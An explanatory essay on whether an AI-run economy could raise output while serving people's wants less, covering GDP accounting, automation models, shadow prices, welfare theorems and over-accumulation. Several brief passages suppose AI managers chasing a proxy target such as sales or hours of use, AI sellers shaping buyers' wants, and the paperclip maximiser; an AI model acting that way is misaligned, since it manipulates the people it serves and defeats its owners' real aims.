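# Could an AI-run economy maximize output at the expense of what people want?

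## What it would mean for output to part from what people want

In an AI-run economy, artificial-intelligence systems would do most of the work and make most of the decisions about what to produce and where to invest. No country has one yet. Economists and AI researchers have asked whether such an economy could keep raising its output while serving people's wants less and less. Some worry about customers who have lost their jobs, others about machines that build machines, and others about advertising or badly chosen targets.

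Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) writes in *AI and the Economy* that the ultimate objective of economic activity is human well-being, and that production matters because it serves that end. Few economists would disagree. The fear is that production could stop serving it. *The Post Science Paradigm of Scientific Discovery* (2025) likens the blind pursuit of growth to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips turns all available matter, including people, into paperclips. The comparison doesn't explain how an economy with customers, prices and owners would reach that point. The paper is fairly hopeful, since it holds that human needs always exceed productive capacity and that AI could narrow the gap.

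A hypothetical economy can illustrate, in figures, how output could part from what people want. It has no foreign trade, and AI systems take over most of its firms over some years.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Household consumption | 70 | 60 |
| Investment in new machines and buildings | 20 | 230 |
| Government services | 10 | 10 |
| Total output | 100 | 300 |

Suppose output triples while the investment share, the part of output that goes into new productive capacity, rises from 20% to about 77%. Households would then buy a seventh less than before, and a government that watched only the growth rate would miss the decline.

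The example assumes that the population has not changed and that the figures are in constant prices. If consumer goods had halved in price and the table did not adjust for it, 60 units of spending would buy what 120 used to buy, and households would have more than before. Consumption may also only be delayed, and the delay may be worthwhile if the new machines go on to make food, houses and medicines. The case becomes troubling if they go on to make mostly more machines.

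### What GDP includes

Output here means gross domestic product, or GDP, the market value of the final goods and services that an economy produces in a period. Statisticians usually add it up by type of spending. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis compiles the American figures, and BEA (2025) gives the formula:

GDP = C + I + G + X − M

C is what people buy, I is business investment, G is what the government buys, X is exports and M is imports. Economists subtract imports because the other terms include foreign-made goods. They call the formula an identity because it is true by definition. Somebody buys whatever firms make, or it goes into stock, which counts as investment. OpenStax's *Measuring the size of the economy*, a textbook chapter, defines investment as newly produced buildings, equipment and housing, plus inventories, and it includes the inventories in this year's GDP even if nobody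 has bought them. So if firms fill a warehouse with unwanted goods, those goods add to that year's output.

Recent American figures show the terms at work. Real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, and BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) lists both investment and consumer spending among the causes. In the earlier, lower estimate that Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, reported, consumer spending rose at a 3.8% rate, business investment at 12.7% and investment in information-processing equipment at 37.4%. Much of that equipment came from abroad. According to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), investment in computers and software added about as much to growth in the quarter as imports of computers and chips took away. So investment was outrunning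 consumption, but consumption was growing too, which is not the pattern in the table. (Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, adds that inflation-adjusted consumer spending stalled in October. That is one month.)

The word "final" in the definition of GDP matters a great deal once machines trade with machines. Macmillan's *Gross Domestic Product (GDP)*, another textbook chapter, defines final goods as those sold to the end user, and intermediate goods as those one firm buys from another as inputs. Suppose a mine sells ore to a smelter for 10, the smelter sells metal to a factory for 25, and the factory sells a refrigerator to a household for 60. Sales total 95, but GDP rises by 60, because the price of the refrigerator already includes the metal and the ore. Adding up each firm's value added (its sales less its purchased inputs) also gives 60, with 10 from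 the mine, 15 from the smelter and 35 from the factory.

AI agents cannot raise GDP simply by buying inputs from one another. If AI purchasing agents ran all three firms and sold the metal back and forth at 25 a hundred times before anyone used it, total sales would climb into the thousands, but GDP would still be 60 because the resales add no value. If the agents tried to take a markup at every step, either the household would have to pay more at the end or another firm in the chain would have to earn less.

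Companies can raise GDP by buying equipment. Suppose the factory makes a robot arm instead of a refrigerator and sells it to the mine for 60. Like the metal, the arm helps to produce other things, but the mine uses it for years rather than using it up in the next batch of ore. National accountants therefore count it as a final good, under investment. The sale adds 60 to GDP, though no household has bought anything. The mine can then dig more ore, for more metal, for more arms. In this way, an economy whose households buy only 60 units could record 230 units of investment.

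Some of that investment may only replace what has worn out. GDP is "gross" because it doesn't subtract wear and tear. The draft international standard for national accounts, the UK Statistics Authority's *System of National Accounts 2025 full chapters* (2024), also provides for a net measure, which subtracts depreciation and the depletion of natural resources. If 200 of the 230 units only replaced old machines, net output in the invented economy would be 100.

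One formal model partly fits this pattern. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) compares a long-run economy without automation to one at 0.25 on the model's automation scale, and assumes that capital wears out faster as automation increases. With automation, replacement investment rises from 0.152 to 0.276 units and consumption falls from 1.246 to 0.916, or from 89% of output to 74%. But output also falls, from 1.399 to 1.235. The model therefore supports the idea that automation can shift output away from consumers, but not the idea that output soars at the same time.

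GDP also differs from throughput, the physical volume of goods, materials and energy that moves through production. If a data centre uses twice as much electricity to give the same answers at the same price, throughput rises but GDP does not, because the electricity is an input. Better software can raise GDP with hardly any extra material. The fear that an economy will strip land and burn fuel to no purpose is about throughput, and GDP growth is a poor guide to that.

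GDP also leaves out some things people value. BEA's *GDP Education* (2020) gives parents' care for their own children and volunteer work as examples. If a father stops helping his daughter with her homework and pays for an AI tutor instead, GDP goes up by the fee, though she may get no more help than before.

### Degrees of an AI-run economy

The definition at the start has two parts, work and decisions, and one can be automated without the other. Robots can do the work in a warehouse whose managers are all human, and human drivers can follow routes chosen by software. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) distinguishes between what automation can technically do, whether it can finance its own expansion or still depends on workers' savings, and how large a part human labour still plays. An economy might have machines that can do nearly every job and still fund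 them with workers' pension savings.

By any of these measures, AI ran little of the economy in late 2026. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* cites Census Bureau data showing that 24.6% of US businesses used AI in any business function between 21 September and 4 October. A survey of executives in *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that adoption was "widespread but shallow". Andon Labs, which produced *Make Me a Million-Bench*, let three leading models start 15 small businesses with $1,000 each and no human help. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 had lost money after 77 hours, though few new businesses of any kind turn a profit in three days.

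### Four meanings of "what people want"

"What people want" is harder to define than GDP. It can mean the wants that economists infer from people's purchases and other choices, called revealed preferences. It can mean what people say they want, in a survey or at the ballot box. It can mean what they would want if they knew the relevant facts and had time to think. It can also mean what makes their lives go well, which is called welfare here. Authors judge welfare by different standards, such as pleasure, satisfaction with life, or health and friendship, so each standard has to be named.

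What one person wants can have four different answers, depending on how it is judged. A woman might pay a monthly fee for a video app and watch it for three hours every evening. Judged by her behaviour, she wants three hours. In a survey, she says she would like to be rid of the app. If she looked through her viewing history and thought it over, she would decide to keep half an hour for the cooking lessons. If the standard is how satisfied she is with her life a year from now, an hour would be best, because she and her sister follow the same serial and call each other about it, which matters to her more than she realises. The national accounts include her subscription fee, which is the same however long she watches.

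Each of these meanings has a weakness. Purchases depend on habit and income as well as wants, so a hungry person with no money reveals no preference for food in a shop. Statements are easy to make, and people often say they want things they will not give up anything for. Nobody can directly observe what people would want on reflection, and anyone who claims to know has an excuse for overruling them. A welfare standard carries the same danger, and there is no agreement on which standard to use.

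GDP tracks what people buy more closely than it tracks other senses of what they want, because it values goods at the prices buyers pay. The match is still loose, since a firm's robot arm and a family's refrigerator count equally if each sells for 60. Output can therefore diverge from what people want in one sense but not in another. In the invented economy, people buy less, but their lives need not be worse if they would gladly have done without the missing ten units. An economy whose consumption had tripled to 210 might still serve people badly if most of the increase went on three-hour evenings.

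### The separate claims

People who worry that an economy could pursue output for its own sake often have different problems in mind. The claims below need separate tests because evidence for one may not support another.

- Production could feed only further production. Firms would put their earnings into machines that make machines, and consumption would stagnate or fall while GDP grew.
- Displaced workers could stop buying. Income would move from wages to owners who spend less of it, and firms would be left with goods they could not sell.
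- People could get goods when they wanted time. Machines would make a short working week affordable, and people would go on working long hours for more things.
- Sellers could shape the wants they serve. AI systems would be good at getting people to buy, and purchases would drift away from what buyers would want on reflection.
- AI managers could pursue the wrong target. A system with orders to raise sales or hours of use would do so at the expense of whatever its owners had hoped the number stood for.
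- Machines could become the main buyers. AI systems would earn and spend on their own account, and production would follow their money. This worry belongs to a larger one, gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence step by step as AI takes over their roles.

Some of these could well happen together. A seller that shapes people's wants may be an AI manager trying to meet a sales target, and people may give up time for goods the seller has taught them to want. But the claim about displaced workers and the claim about production feeding production are in tension, though writers often treat them as one.

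By the identity, if consumption falls from 70 to 60 as workers lose their wages, while investment stays at 20 and government at 10, output drops from 100 units to 90. If firms also cancel half of their planned machines because they see no customers for what the machines would make, output drops to 80. A shortage of buyers therefore implies that output stalls or shrinks and factories stand idle. For output to reach 300 with consumption at 60, investment has to rise by 210 while households are buying less, and somebody has to find that investment worth paying for.

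So the disagreement is about investment. In the shortage story, firms build capacity to sell to people, directly or through other firms, and they stop when people stop buying. In the runaway story, firms also build because other machine-owning firms will buy the machines, or because their owners want the capacity for its own sake. A fall in consumption fits both stories equally well. The two might hold in different countries, or one after the other in the same country, but a single economy cannot be short of spending and triple its output in the same year.

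## How consumer spending ties production to wants

A firm that makes things nobody will pay for loses money, whether people or machines run it. A steel mill can sell to a robot factory, and the robot factory to a mine, but each buys only because it expects to sell something itself. The chain has to end with someone who wants the product for its own sake. Automation changes how firms make things and who earns the income, but on this argument it gives firms no new reason to make what nobody wants. A firm that did so would use up its capital while its rivals outbid it for energy and materials.

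*Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (McAllester, 2026) works out the argument for an extreme case, an economy in which people only consume and take no part in production or management.

### A model of full automation

McAllester's model has a list of goods and a list of production processes. Each process uses up some goods and makes others in fixed proportions, and it can run at any rate from zero upwards. There is also an endowment, a steady supply of natural resources such as land. For each good:

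net output = endowment + what the processes make − what the processes use up

The net output of a good is whatever the production processes leave over. It cannot be negative, since the processes cannot use more of a good than there is. Consumers are offered the net output at prices that lead them to buy exactly that amount. If every engine goes into a car, the net output of engines is zero. McAllester calls such a good internal and sets its consumer price at zero.

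The economy's objective is to maximise consumption, with each good weighted by its price. An extra engine therefore adds nothing to the total until it helps to make a car. McAllester compares purchases to votes on what the economy should produce.

A central planner could try to solve this as one enormous calculation. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich, who published a booklet on such problems in 1939, found that the solution comes with a set of shadow prices. The shadow price of an intermediate good is its value, worked out from what it adds to the final goods people buy. In McAllester's version of the theorem, no small change in a plan would raise the total if and only if there are shadow prices at which

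- every process in use breaks even, and
- no idle process could make a profit.

A planner who maximises price-weighted consumption can arrive at the same plan as many separate firms that each consider only their own profit.

### Engines, cars and loaves

Suppose an economy has 100 units of energy and no other scarce resource. An engine takes 1 unit of energy, a car takes 1 engine and 1 more unit, and a loaf takes 1 unit. Consumers will pay 3 for a car and 1 for a loaf, however many are on sale, and they have no use for an engine on its own.

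| Use of the energy | Cars | Loaves | Leftover engines | Value to consumers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything into cars | 50 | 0 | 0 | 150 |
| Everything into bread | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Some of each | 30 | 40 | 0 | 130 |
| Too many engines | 40 | 0 | 20 | 120 |

The first plan is the best. At its shadow prices, engine makers and car makers must break even. Engine makers do so only if an engine sells for the price of the one unit of energy it takes, and car makers only if an engine and a unit of energy together cost 3. An engine and a unit of energy must therefore each be priced at 1.5. This matches the value of one more unit of energy, which would allow half a car more, worth 1.5. A bakery would pay 1.5 for the energy to make a loaf that sells for 1, so it stays shut.

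An engine maker who pays 1.5 for energy gets it back when a car factory buys the engine. If no factory does, the maker loses 1.5. The makers of the 20 leftover engines in the last row lose 30 in total, which is exactly how far that plan falls short of the best one. Nobody has to forbid useless engines, because whoever makes them bears the whole loss. A surplus can also hurt makers who do find a buyer. Koopmans's (1975) Nobel lecture, *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses*, includes among the conditions for an optimum that any good in surplus has a price of zero. With engines left unused, even the makers who sold theirs would get nothing for them.

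The fixed prices in the example are artificial. If bread vanished from the shops, people would soon offer more than 1 for a loaf, and above 1.5 the bakeries would reopen. With both goods on sale, the price of a car would settle at twice that of a loaf, because a car takes twice the energy to make. McAllester therefore has the economy measure prices repeatedly as the plan changes. He acknowledges that his formal test has a gap. It counts a good that nobody makes as internal and gives it a consumer price of zero, so a plan with no bread could pass even if people were hungry. Someone has to try opening a bakery for the test to register the demand for bread.

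### Where the final prices come from

Kantorovich's mathematics works for other objectives too. In the essay on Soviet planning *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, Shalizi (2012) points out that Kantorovich avoided choosing prices. Kantorovich had planners fix the proportions of the goods, say three nappies to every towel, and then maximised the output of that "given assortment".

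A different objective could change both the plan and the prices in the example. Suppose a planner awards 2 points for every loose engine and 3 for every car, with nothing extra for the engine inside it. The best plan is then to make 100 engines and no cars. The shadow price of energy rises to 2, engine makers break even, and a car factory would pay 4 for its inputs to make something worth 3. The plan meets both of the theorem's conditions, but consumers get nothing. A rich buyer who wanted engines for their own sake would have the same effect as the planner. Shadow prices pass demand back from final goods to inputs, so they tie production to what people want only as long as people's spending sets the final prices.

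Whether an AI-run economy would keep its markets depends partly on whether a planner could do without them. Bentzel's *Award ceremony speech* credits both prizewinners, Kantorovich and Koopmans, with showing that local managers can make production decisions without losing efficiency if they calculate their profits using shadow prices. Koopmans, however, said that Kantorovich had not gone far into the question of decentralisation. Shalizi doubts that a planner could compute a plan for a whole economy. The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983, and a plan has to treat a coat in Moscow and a coat in Smolensk as different goods. He estimated in 2012 that, with a thousand locations, one plan would take about a thousand years, even on a machine that could handle 12 million variables in a second. Faster computers would shorten that, but a planner would still have to find out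 what people want. Shalizi thinks that the essential information is what sells and what doesn't, and that nobody has proposed a substitute for the market that is as rich or as easy to use.

### The first welfare theorem

Economists have a more general version of the argument. An allocation of goods is Pareto efficient if no feasible change could make one person better off without making another worse off. The first welfare theorem, which Hammond (1997), in *The Efficiency Theorems and Market Failure*, calls the first efficiency theorem, holds that competitive markets in equilibrium are Pareto efficient, provided that:

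- everything people care about has a price, including effects on bystanders;
- no buyer or seller is big enough to move prices;
- each consumer chooses what they most prefer among the things they can afford; and
- there is always some small change in their purchases that a consumer would prefer (economists call this local non-satiation).

Suppose some other allocation would make Ana better off and nobody worse off. At today's prices, Ana's new basket must cost more than her present one, or she would have bought it already. Everyone else's new basket must cost at least as much as their present one, because a cheaper basket they liked just as well would have left them money for something better. The new allocation therefore costs more in total. But firms that maximise profit already make the most valuable collection of goods their resources allow, which is worth 150 in the example, so the economy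 cannot produce the other allocation.

The proof does not depend on who runs the firms, so it also holds for AI managers if they maximise profit and take prices as given.

### AI-run firms that lost money

A few small experiments show what happens when AI-run firms buy or make the wrong things. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Stockholm café that Andon Labs put under an AI manager with a budget of $21,000. The manager ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, and canned tomatoes that weren't used in any dish on the menu. About a month after opening, the café had taken $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000 of its budget, though some of that was set-up cost.

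Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an office shop run by a version of the company's Claude model. The shop had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0, according to the instructions quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, a blog post on the first phase. The shop's early mistakes benefited its customers. Anthropic reported that its steepest loss came from selling metal cubes for less than it had paid. The shop rarely had a losing week after the company gave it better tools and had it check costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

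In Andon Labs' later test of 15 businesses, the model with the smallest average loss, $89, made no sales. Faisal reports that it had determined that doing nothing was most profitable. In the terms of Kantorovich's theorem, it left an unprofitable process idle.

These were tiny firms with fixed budgets, and people could shut them down. Their results support the claim that AI managers run into the same losses as human ones, but they don't show what would happen at a large firm whose owners are willing to keep paying for gloves.

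### Whose wants the market counts

In the example, nobody earns a wage and no firm makes a profit, so all the income goes to the owners of the energy. They receive 1.5 for each of 100 units, or 150 in total, which equals the total price of the 50 cars. If ten people own 10 units each, each has 15 to spend. If one person owns all 100, the other nine have nothing to spend, and producers will supply bread for the owner's ducks before bread for a hungry neighbour. The first welfare theorem holds in both cases. Hammond gives the example of a dictator who consumes everything except what his slaves need to stay alive, which can be Pareto efficient because any gain for the slaves might be a loss for him.

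These votes are already unequal in the United States. *Have U.S. consumers gone “K-shaped”?* (Horwich, 2026) compares estimates of the share of consumer spending that comes from the top tenth of households by income. The share was 23% in 2024 according to the official spending survey, and 25.7% in 2023 according to a prototype government measure, which shows a slightly higher share in 2000. Moody's, a credit-rating firm, estimates more than 45%, but it infers spending from data on wealth and saving, and critics find the result implausible. Even by the lowest estimate, the average household in the top tenth casts more than twice as many votes as the average household overall.

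McAllester sets fairness aside, though he thinks prices would reflect human values better if everyone had the same basic income. Shalizi also blames gross inequality rather than exchange itself. The second welfare theorem partly supports them, since it holds that markets can reach almost any efficient allocation if the government first redistributes wealth in the right way. Its conditions are stricter than those of the first theorem, and in a companion to his paper on the first, also titled *Post-AGI Economies* (2026), Elija Perrier argues that very capable AI would add further conditions. For instance, if no quantity of goods could make up for losing certain rights, redistributing money would not be enough.

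So consumer spending usually ties production to the wants of people with money. If ownership became concentrated enough, an economy could satisfy every condition of the theorem and still do very little for most of its population.

### Harms and goods without a price

Suppose each car gives off fumes, and the neighbours would together pay 1.2 per car to be rid of them. A car is then worth 1.8 on balance, and 50 cars are worth 90. The 100 loaves would be worth 100, so the economy should bake bread. It keeps making cars because nobody's accounts include the cost of the fumes.

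A charge of 1.2 per car would correct this. Car makers would keep 1.8 from each sale. Bakeries could pay up to 1 for a unit of energy, which would bring the cost of a car's inputs to 2, more than car makers would keep, so the car factories would close. Hammond calls such charges Pigou prices and sets them equal to the total damage that one more unit of the harm does to everybody. So the harm need not be a reason to give up on markets, but somebody has to measure it and have the power to collect the charge.

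It is harder to tie production to wants through consumer spending when many people share a good, such as clean air or a flood barrier. In principle, each person would pay a separate price for the same barrier, based on its value to them. But people have an incentive to understate that value and let others pay. An AI-run economy could therefore produce cars efficiently and never build the barrier, even if everyone would rather have the barrier.

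### Extra conditions for AI agents

The classical theorem assumes that people choose for themselves and that machines are only tools. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, restates it for an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), where AI systems may also shop for people, bargain with them or influence them. He proves that markets are still efficient under seven conditions. The table states each condition in plain words, with an invented case that would violate it.

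| Condition | A case that breaks it |
|---|---|
| A fixed rule determines whose welfare counts before trade begins | A court decides halfway through that some AI systems count |
| Rights that matter to welfare have a price, an owner or legal protection | A firm sells copies of a singer's voice, and no law covers voices |
| An AI agent that chooses for someone serves that person's welfare, or a charge corrects the difference | A shopping agent misreads its user |
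| Nobody can alter another's beliefs or wants without paying for it or answering to a regulator | An app makes its users crave it |
| Buyers can verify quality, origin and liability | AI forges safety certificates |
| Nobody can move prices, and everyone chooses the best they can afford | One company owns all the energy |
| Some small change in what they buy would always leave a person better off | A person already has all they want |

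The last two come directly from the classical theorem. The last one could matter more in a very rich economy. If some people have all they want, Hammond's weaker result still applies, and no other allocation could make everybody better off at once. But the market might then waste goods on those people when others could use them.

With forged certificates, sales would no longer reflect what people want, even though every firm still had paying customers. Suppose a loaf made partly of sawdust takes half a unit of energy, and buyers cannot tell it from a real one, so both sell for 1. Bakers who use sawdust can now outbid the car factories for all 100 units of energy and make 200 loaves, which sell for 200 in total. Recorded output is higher than it was with 50 cars, at least until buyers notice the sawdust.

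The condition about beliefs and wants is more fundamental, because the theorem's standard for an allocation is consumers' preferences, which a seller may have altered. Hammond calls it a value judgement to measure consumers' welfare by their choices, and notes that governments reject that judgement when they ban narcotics or make children go to school.

If one of Perrier's conditions fails, his proof no longer applies, and the market may or may not be efficient. He also shows that if a shopping agent's score for any affordable basket is never off by more than some amount, measured on the same scale as the user's welfare, the user loses at most twice that amount. Small scoring errors therefore do little harm, but nobody yet knows how to measure a person's welfare on such a scale.

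### Scale and time

McAllester's model is linear, so a process that doubles its inputs exactly doubles its output, but much real production doesn't work this way. A program, for example, costs a lot to write and almost nothing to copy, which favours the biggest firm. Koopmans warned that such increasing returns undermine competition, and Shalizi adds that they lead to monopoly and lasting profits. An AI company that dominated its market could keep its prices high and sell less than people would gladly have bought at cost. It would then fail to serve wants by producing too little rather than too much.

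The model is also static, as McAllester notes. An engine is used up when it goes into a car, and nothing in the model lasts from one year to the next, so every input must contribute immediately to something consumers buy. A real firm that buys a robot arm is betting on sales several years away, and its future customers may be other firms that are also buying robot arms. The static model cannot settle whether firms could keep selling to each other indefinitely, with sales to consumers always a few years off. McAllester asks only that whatever procedure moves the economy from one plan to the next keep aiming at price-weighted consumption, and he does not say how it might fail to do so.

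## Investment that never reaches consumers

More than a century ago, economists already debated whether firms could keep selling to one another forever.

### One worker left

Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky, an economist in the Russian Empire, rejected the common view that capitalism must end up with unsold goods because workers are too poor to buy them. *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital* (Bukharin, 1925) quotes a passage in which Tugan-Baranovsky imagined that machines had replaced every worker but one. The last worker keeps the machines running, which make new machines as well as consumer goods for the capitalists. If the capitalists decide to consume less, the economy makes fewer consumer goods and more machines. Coal and iron go into producing more coal and iron until the minerals run out.

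Tugan-Baranovsky thought that all goods would sell as long as industries grew in the right proportions. A foundry that buys coal adds to demand just as a family does, so total demand could grow while consumption fell. He admitted that this sounded absurd. He also believed that real economies were moving in that direction, because mining and machine-building were growing faster than the industries that served consumers.

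In *The Accumulation of Capital*, the Marxist Rosa Luxemburg asked whom production is for if capitalists reinvest their profits only to expand it. She argued that they would be building machines in order to build more machines. She called this a "merry-go-round in thin air" and did not believe that real capitalism worked that way. She also objected that Tugan-Baranovsky's proof was only arithmetic. A table of figures can show that sales and purchases balance every year, but not why anyone would keep producing.

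Bukharin disagreed with both of them. Against Tugan-Baranovsky, he argued that the machines end up producing consumer goods. A new machine shop uses a lot of coal and iron, but its machines go to textile mills, which then make more cloth. Because every stage runs at the same time, the mines and machine shops can easily seem to serve only each other. If coal and iron really went only into more coal and iron, Bukharin wrote, the last worker might as well spit at the ceiling all day. An economy as automated as the one in the thought experiment would produce far more consumer goods than its capitalists could use.

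The growth of machine-building is also weak evidence that production has become an end in itself. Luxemburg argued that technical progress shifts work towards making machines and materials under any economic system, and expected this to happen faster under socialism. She quotes the Marxist Karl Kautsky's example of a shirt. A peasant household once grew the flax and made the linen itself, while hundreds of firms now contribute to one shirt by supplying cotton, rails and steam engines. Most of these firms never sell to consumers, but they still help make a shirt that someone wears.

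Kautsky also objected on technical grounds that Tugan-Baranovsky's arithmetic for falling consumption covered only the moment when a stationary economy starts to grow. The mathematician John von Neumann's growth model, devised in the 1930s, has no such restriction. In his model, processes turn goods into other goods and can expand without limit. Workers' necessities count as an input, much like fuel, and all other income goes back into production.

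Suppose that in such an economy, mines use up 1 tonne of iron to produce 4 tonnes of coal, and foundries use up 1 tonne of coal to produce 1 tonne of iron. If the economy begins with 20 tonnes of coal and 10 of iron and puts all of it into production, it has 40 tonnes of coal and 20 of iron a year later, and it can double again every year. If iron costs twice as much as coal, both industries earn a profit of 100% a year, the same as the growth rate. Von Neumann proved that the two rates match in general. If households took a tenth of each stock every year for stoves and pans, growth would fall to 80%.

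This exposes a gap in the argument that losses stop useless production. Makers of unwanted engines lose money when the chain of sales has to end with a final buyer. The coal and iron economy has no such buyer, so every firm profits without a single consumer. The owners discover a problem only if they try to spend their wealth and find that coal and iron can't be turned into anything they want.

### The golden rule of saving

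Most real production needs workers as well as machines, which limits how far investment can raise output. If the number of workers stays the same, each extra machine adds less output than the one before but wears out just as fast. Geerolf (2018), in *Reassessing Dynamic Efficiency*, explains that more investment always raises long-run output but may not raise consumption, because a larger capital stock needs more upkeep.

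In 1961 the American economist Edmund Phelps described the saving rate that gives the highest consumption an economy can sustain. Economists call it the golden rule. Suppose that output per head equals capital per head to the power 1/3, and that 10% of the capital needs replacing every year. Capital stops growing when saving only just covers replacement:

saving rate × capital^(1/3) = 0.1 × capital

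The table gives the long-run result for three saving rates, per head of population.

| Saving rate | Capital | Output | Replacement | Consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% (one third) | 6.1 | 1.83 | 0.61 | 1.22 |
| 60% | 14.7 | 2.45 | 1.47 | 0.98 |
| 90% | 27.0 | 3.00 | 2.70 | 0.30 |

In this example, the golden-rule saving rate, which gives people the most consumption in the long run, is one third. People who save 90% have the highest output and the lowest consumption, since nearly everything they make goes to replace worn-out machines. One more unit of capital would add about 0.04 to their output each year, but maintaining it would take 0.10. Economists call this excess of capital over-accumulation.

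The waste is unusually clear because ending it need not make anyone worse off. If the people who save 90% of their income saved a third instead, and their factories could switch to consumer goods, consumption would jump from 0.30 to 2.00. It would then fall gradually to 1.22 as the surplus machines wore out, staying above its original level throughout. Raising saving is harder to recommend because, as Geerolf notes, a country that saves too little can increase its future consumption only if people alive today give something up.

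So an economy can produce more and leave people with less. But output in this economy doesn't grow forever. It settles at 3.00, and even if people saved everything and ate nothing, it would stop growing at 3.16.

### How automation changes the result

Automation could remove that ceiling. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models of AI and growth. In its basic model, accumulating capital can't sustain growth while workers remain essential, because a shortage of workers eventually limits output. If machines can substitute for workers well enough, output becomes roughly proportional to capital, each new machine adds as much as the last, and growth depends on how much people save.

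Suppose an economy produces 20% of its capital stock each year and 5% of the stock wears out. Its growth rate is then:

growth rate = saving rate × 20% − 5%

Saving 50% gives growth of 5% a year, and saving 90% gives 13%. If output starts at 100, consumption develops as follows.

| Year | Consumption when saving 50% | Consumption when saving 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 10 |
| 10 | 81 | 34 |
| 20 | 133 | 115 |
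| 22 | 146 | 147 |
| 30 | 216 | 391 |

The high savers at first consume a fifth as much as the others, but overtake them after about 22 years. After 32 years they have also consumed as much in total. A saving rate that would be ruinous in Phelps's economy can therefore be worthwhile in an automated one.

People who saved 99% would start with a consumption of 1, but after about 146 years they would consume more than the 90% savers. For any saving rate below 100%, a higher one eventually gives more consumption, so someone who cared only about the distant future would always have reason to save a little more. But at 100%, where growth reaches its maximum of 15%, nobody ever consumes anything.

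A high investment share is therefore wasteful in an economy like this only if people postpone consumption forever or the capital proves useless. Suppose that after 22 years the machines turn out to make nothing people want, or a new technology makes them worthless. By then the high savers have consumed 870 fewer units than the people who saved half, a difference of nearly nine times the economy's first-year output.

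Physical limits could also make the golden rule apply again. Machines need land, energy and minerals, and Tugan-Baranovsky's thought experiment ends when the minerals run out. If any of these became scarce enough, extra machines would add less and less, and an economy that kept saving 90% would eventually waste most of its savings.

### Who would save so much

A patient family might choose to save 90% of output for its own benefit. Economists often assume that a 1% rise in consumption is worth the same to people however rich they are. On that assumption, a family that values next year's enjoyment 2% less than this year's would consume 2% of its capital each year. Since output is 20% of capital, the family would consume a tenth of output and save the other 90%. A family that discounted the future by 10% a year would save half. The two columns in the table could describe people who differ only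 in patience.

Some owners might never intend to spend their money on consumption. They might want wealth for safety, status or power, or to leave to children who also never spend it. A government might want factories in case of war. Such owners are the buyers of last resort that Luxemburg could not find, and machines can keep producing machines for them at a profit as long as their money lasts.

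Over-accumulation can also happen when nobody wants it. The economist Peter Diamond showed in 1965 that workers saving for retirement can together build up too much capital, even in competitive markets where everyone acts sensibly. Each worker needs to provide for old age and takes the available return as given. Geerolf points out that in that situation, a pension system in which the young pay the old directly could leave everyone better off, because people would no longer need to build surplus machines to fund their retirement.

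Whoever chooses to save, somebody has to have the income to do it. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* asks when automation could pay for itself without workers' savings. Its model includes "artificial labour", meaning AI systems that do people's work but that firms can own and multiply like machines. In the terms of *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, an economy reaches breakaway when:

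saving from capital income + saving from artificial-labour income ≥ the cost of maintaining automation and extending it

Suppose that output is 100, of which workers earn 40, owners of ordinary capital 30 and owners of artificial labour 30. Owners save 40% of their income and workers save 10%. Keeping automation going costs 26, but owners save only 24, so the other 2 must come from the 4 that workers save. AI then takes over more tasks, and output slips to 98 because there isn't yet enough AI capacity to produce as much as the workers it replaced. Workers now earn 28 and owners 70. The cost of automation has risen to 27, but owners now save 28, so they can cover it without workers' savings.

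Automation can therefore become self-financing while it makes the economy poorer. Before breakaway, workers could slow the process by saving less. Afterwards it no longer needs their savings, though it still depends on the owners' decisions. The model assumes fixed saving rates and a required pace of automation, so it can't explain why owners would want to keep automating. In the example, the owners also consume 42 of their 70 units.

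### Tests for over-accumulation

Economists have tried to find out whether real countries invest too much. The obvious method is to compare the return on capital with the growth rate, because a return below growth suggests over-accumulation. But the answer depends on which return is used. *Assessing Dynamic Efficiency* (Abel, Mankiw and colleagues, 1989) cites an average return of 0.3% a year after inflation on US Treasury bills from 1926 to 1986, well below growth, and a return of about 10% from company profits, well above it.

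Abel and colleagues instead compared what capital earns with what the economy invests. Suppose capital earns 100 a year and firms invest 110, so owners put in more than they get out. They could cut investment by 1% this year, consume the difference and make up for next year's lost output by cutting next year's investment by about 0.9%. The cut shrinks every year as a share of investment, so nobody ever has to consume less later. If capital earned 110 and firms invested 100, the cuts would grow until no investment was left.

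By this test the United States was not over-accumulating. Capital income exceeded investment by more than 8% of national output in every year from 1929 to 1985. Abel and colleagues found that capital income also exceeded investment in Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Canada and Japan in every year from 1960 to 1984. Japan invested 28% of its output in 1984, but its capital income was 38% of output.

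Geerolf repeated the test with two corrections. Self-employed people's income is partly pay for their work, so he counted only a third of it as capital income. He also removed land rent, because land isn't produced by investment. Abel and colleagues had allowed about 5% of output for land rent in every country, but Geerolf put Japan's at about 17%. After these corrections, none of the 16 countries he examined clearly passed, and Japan and South Korea had accumulated too much capital.

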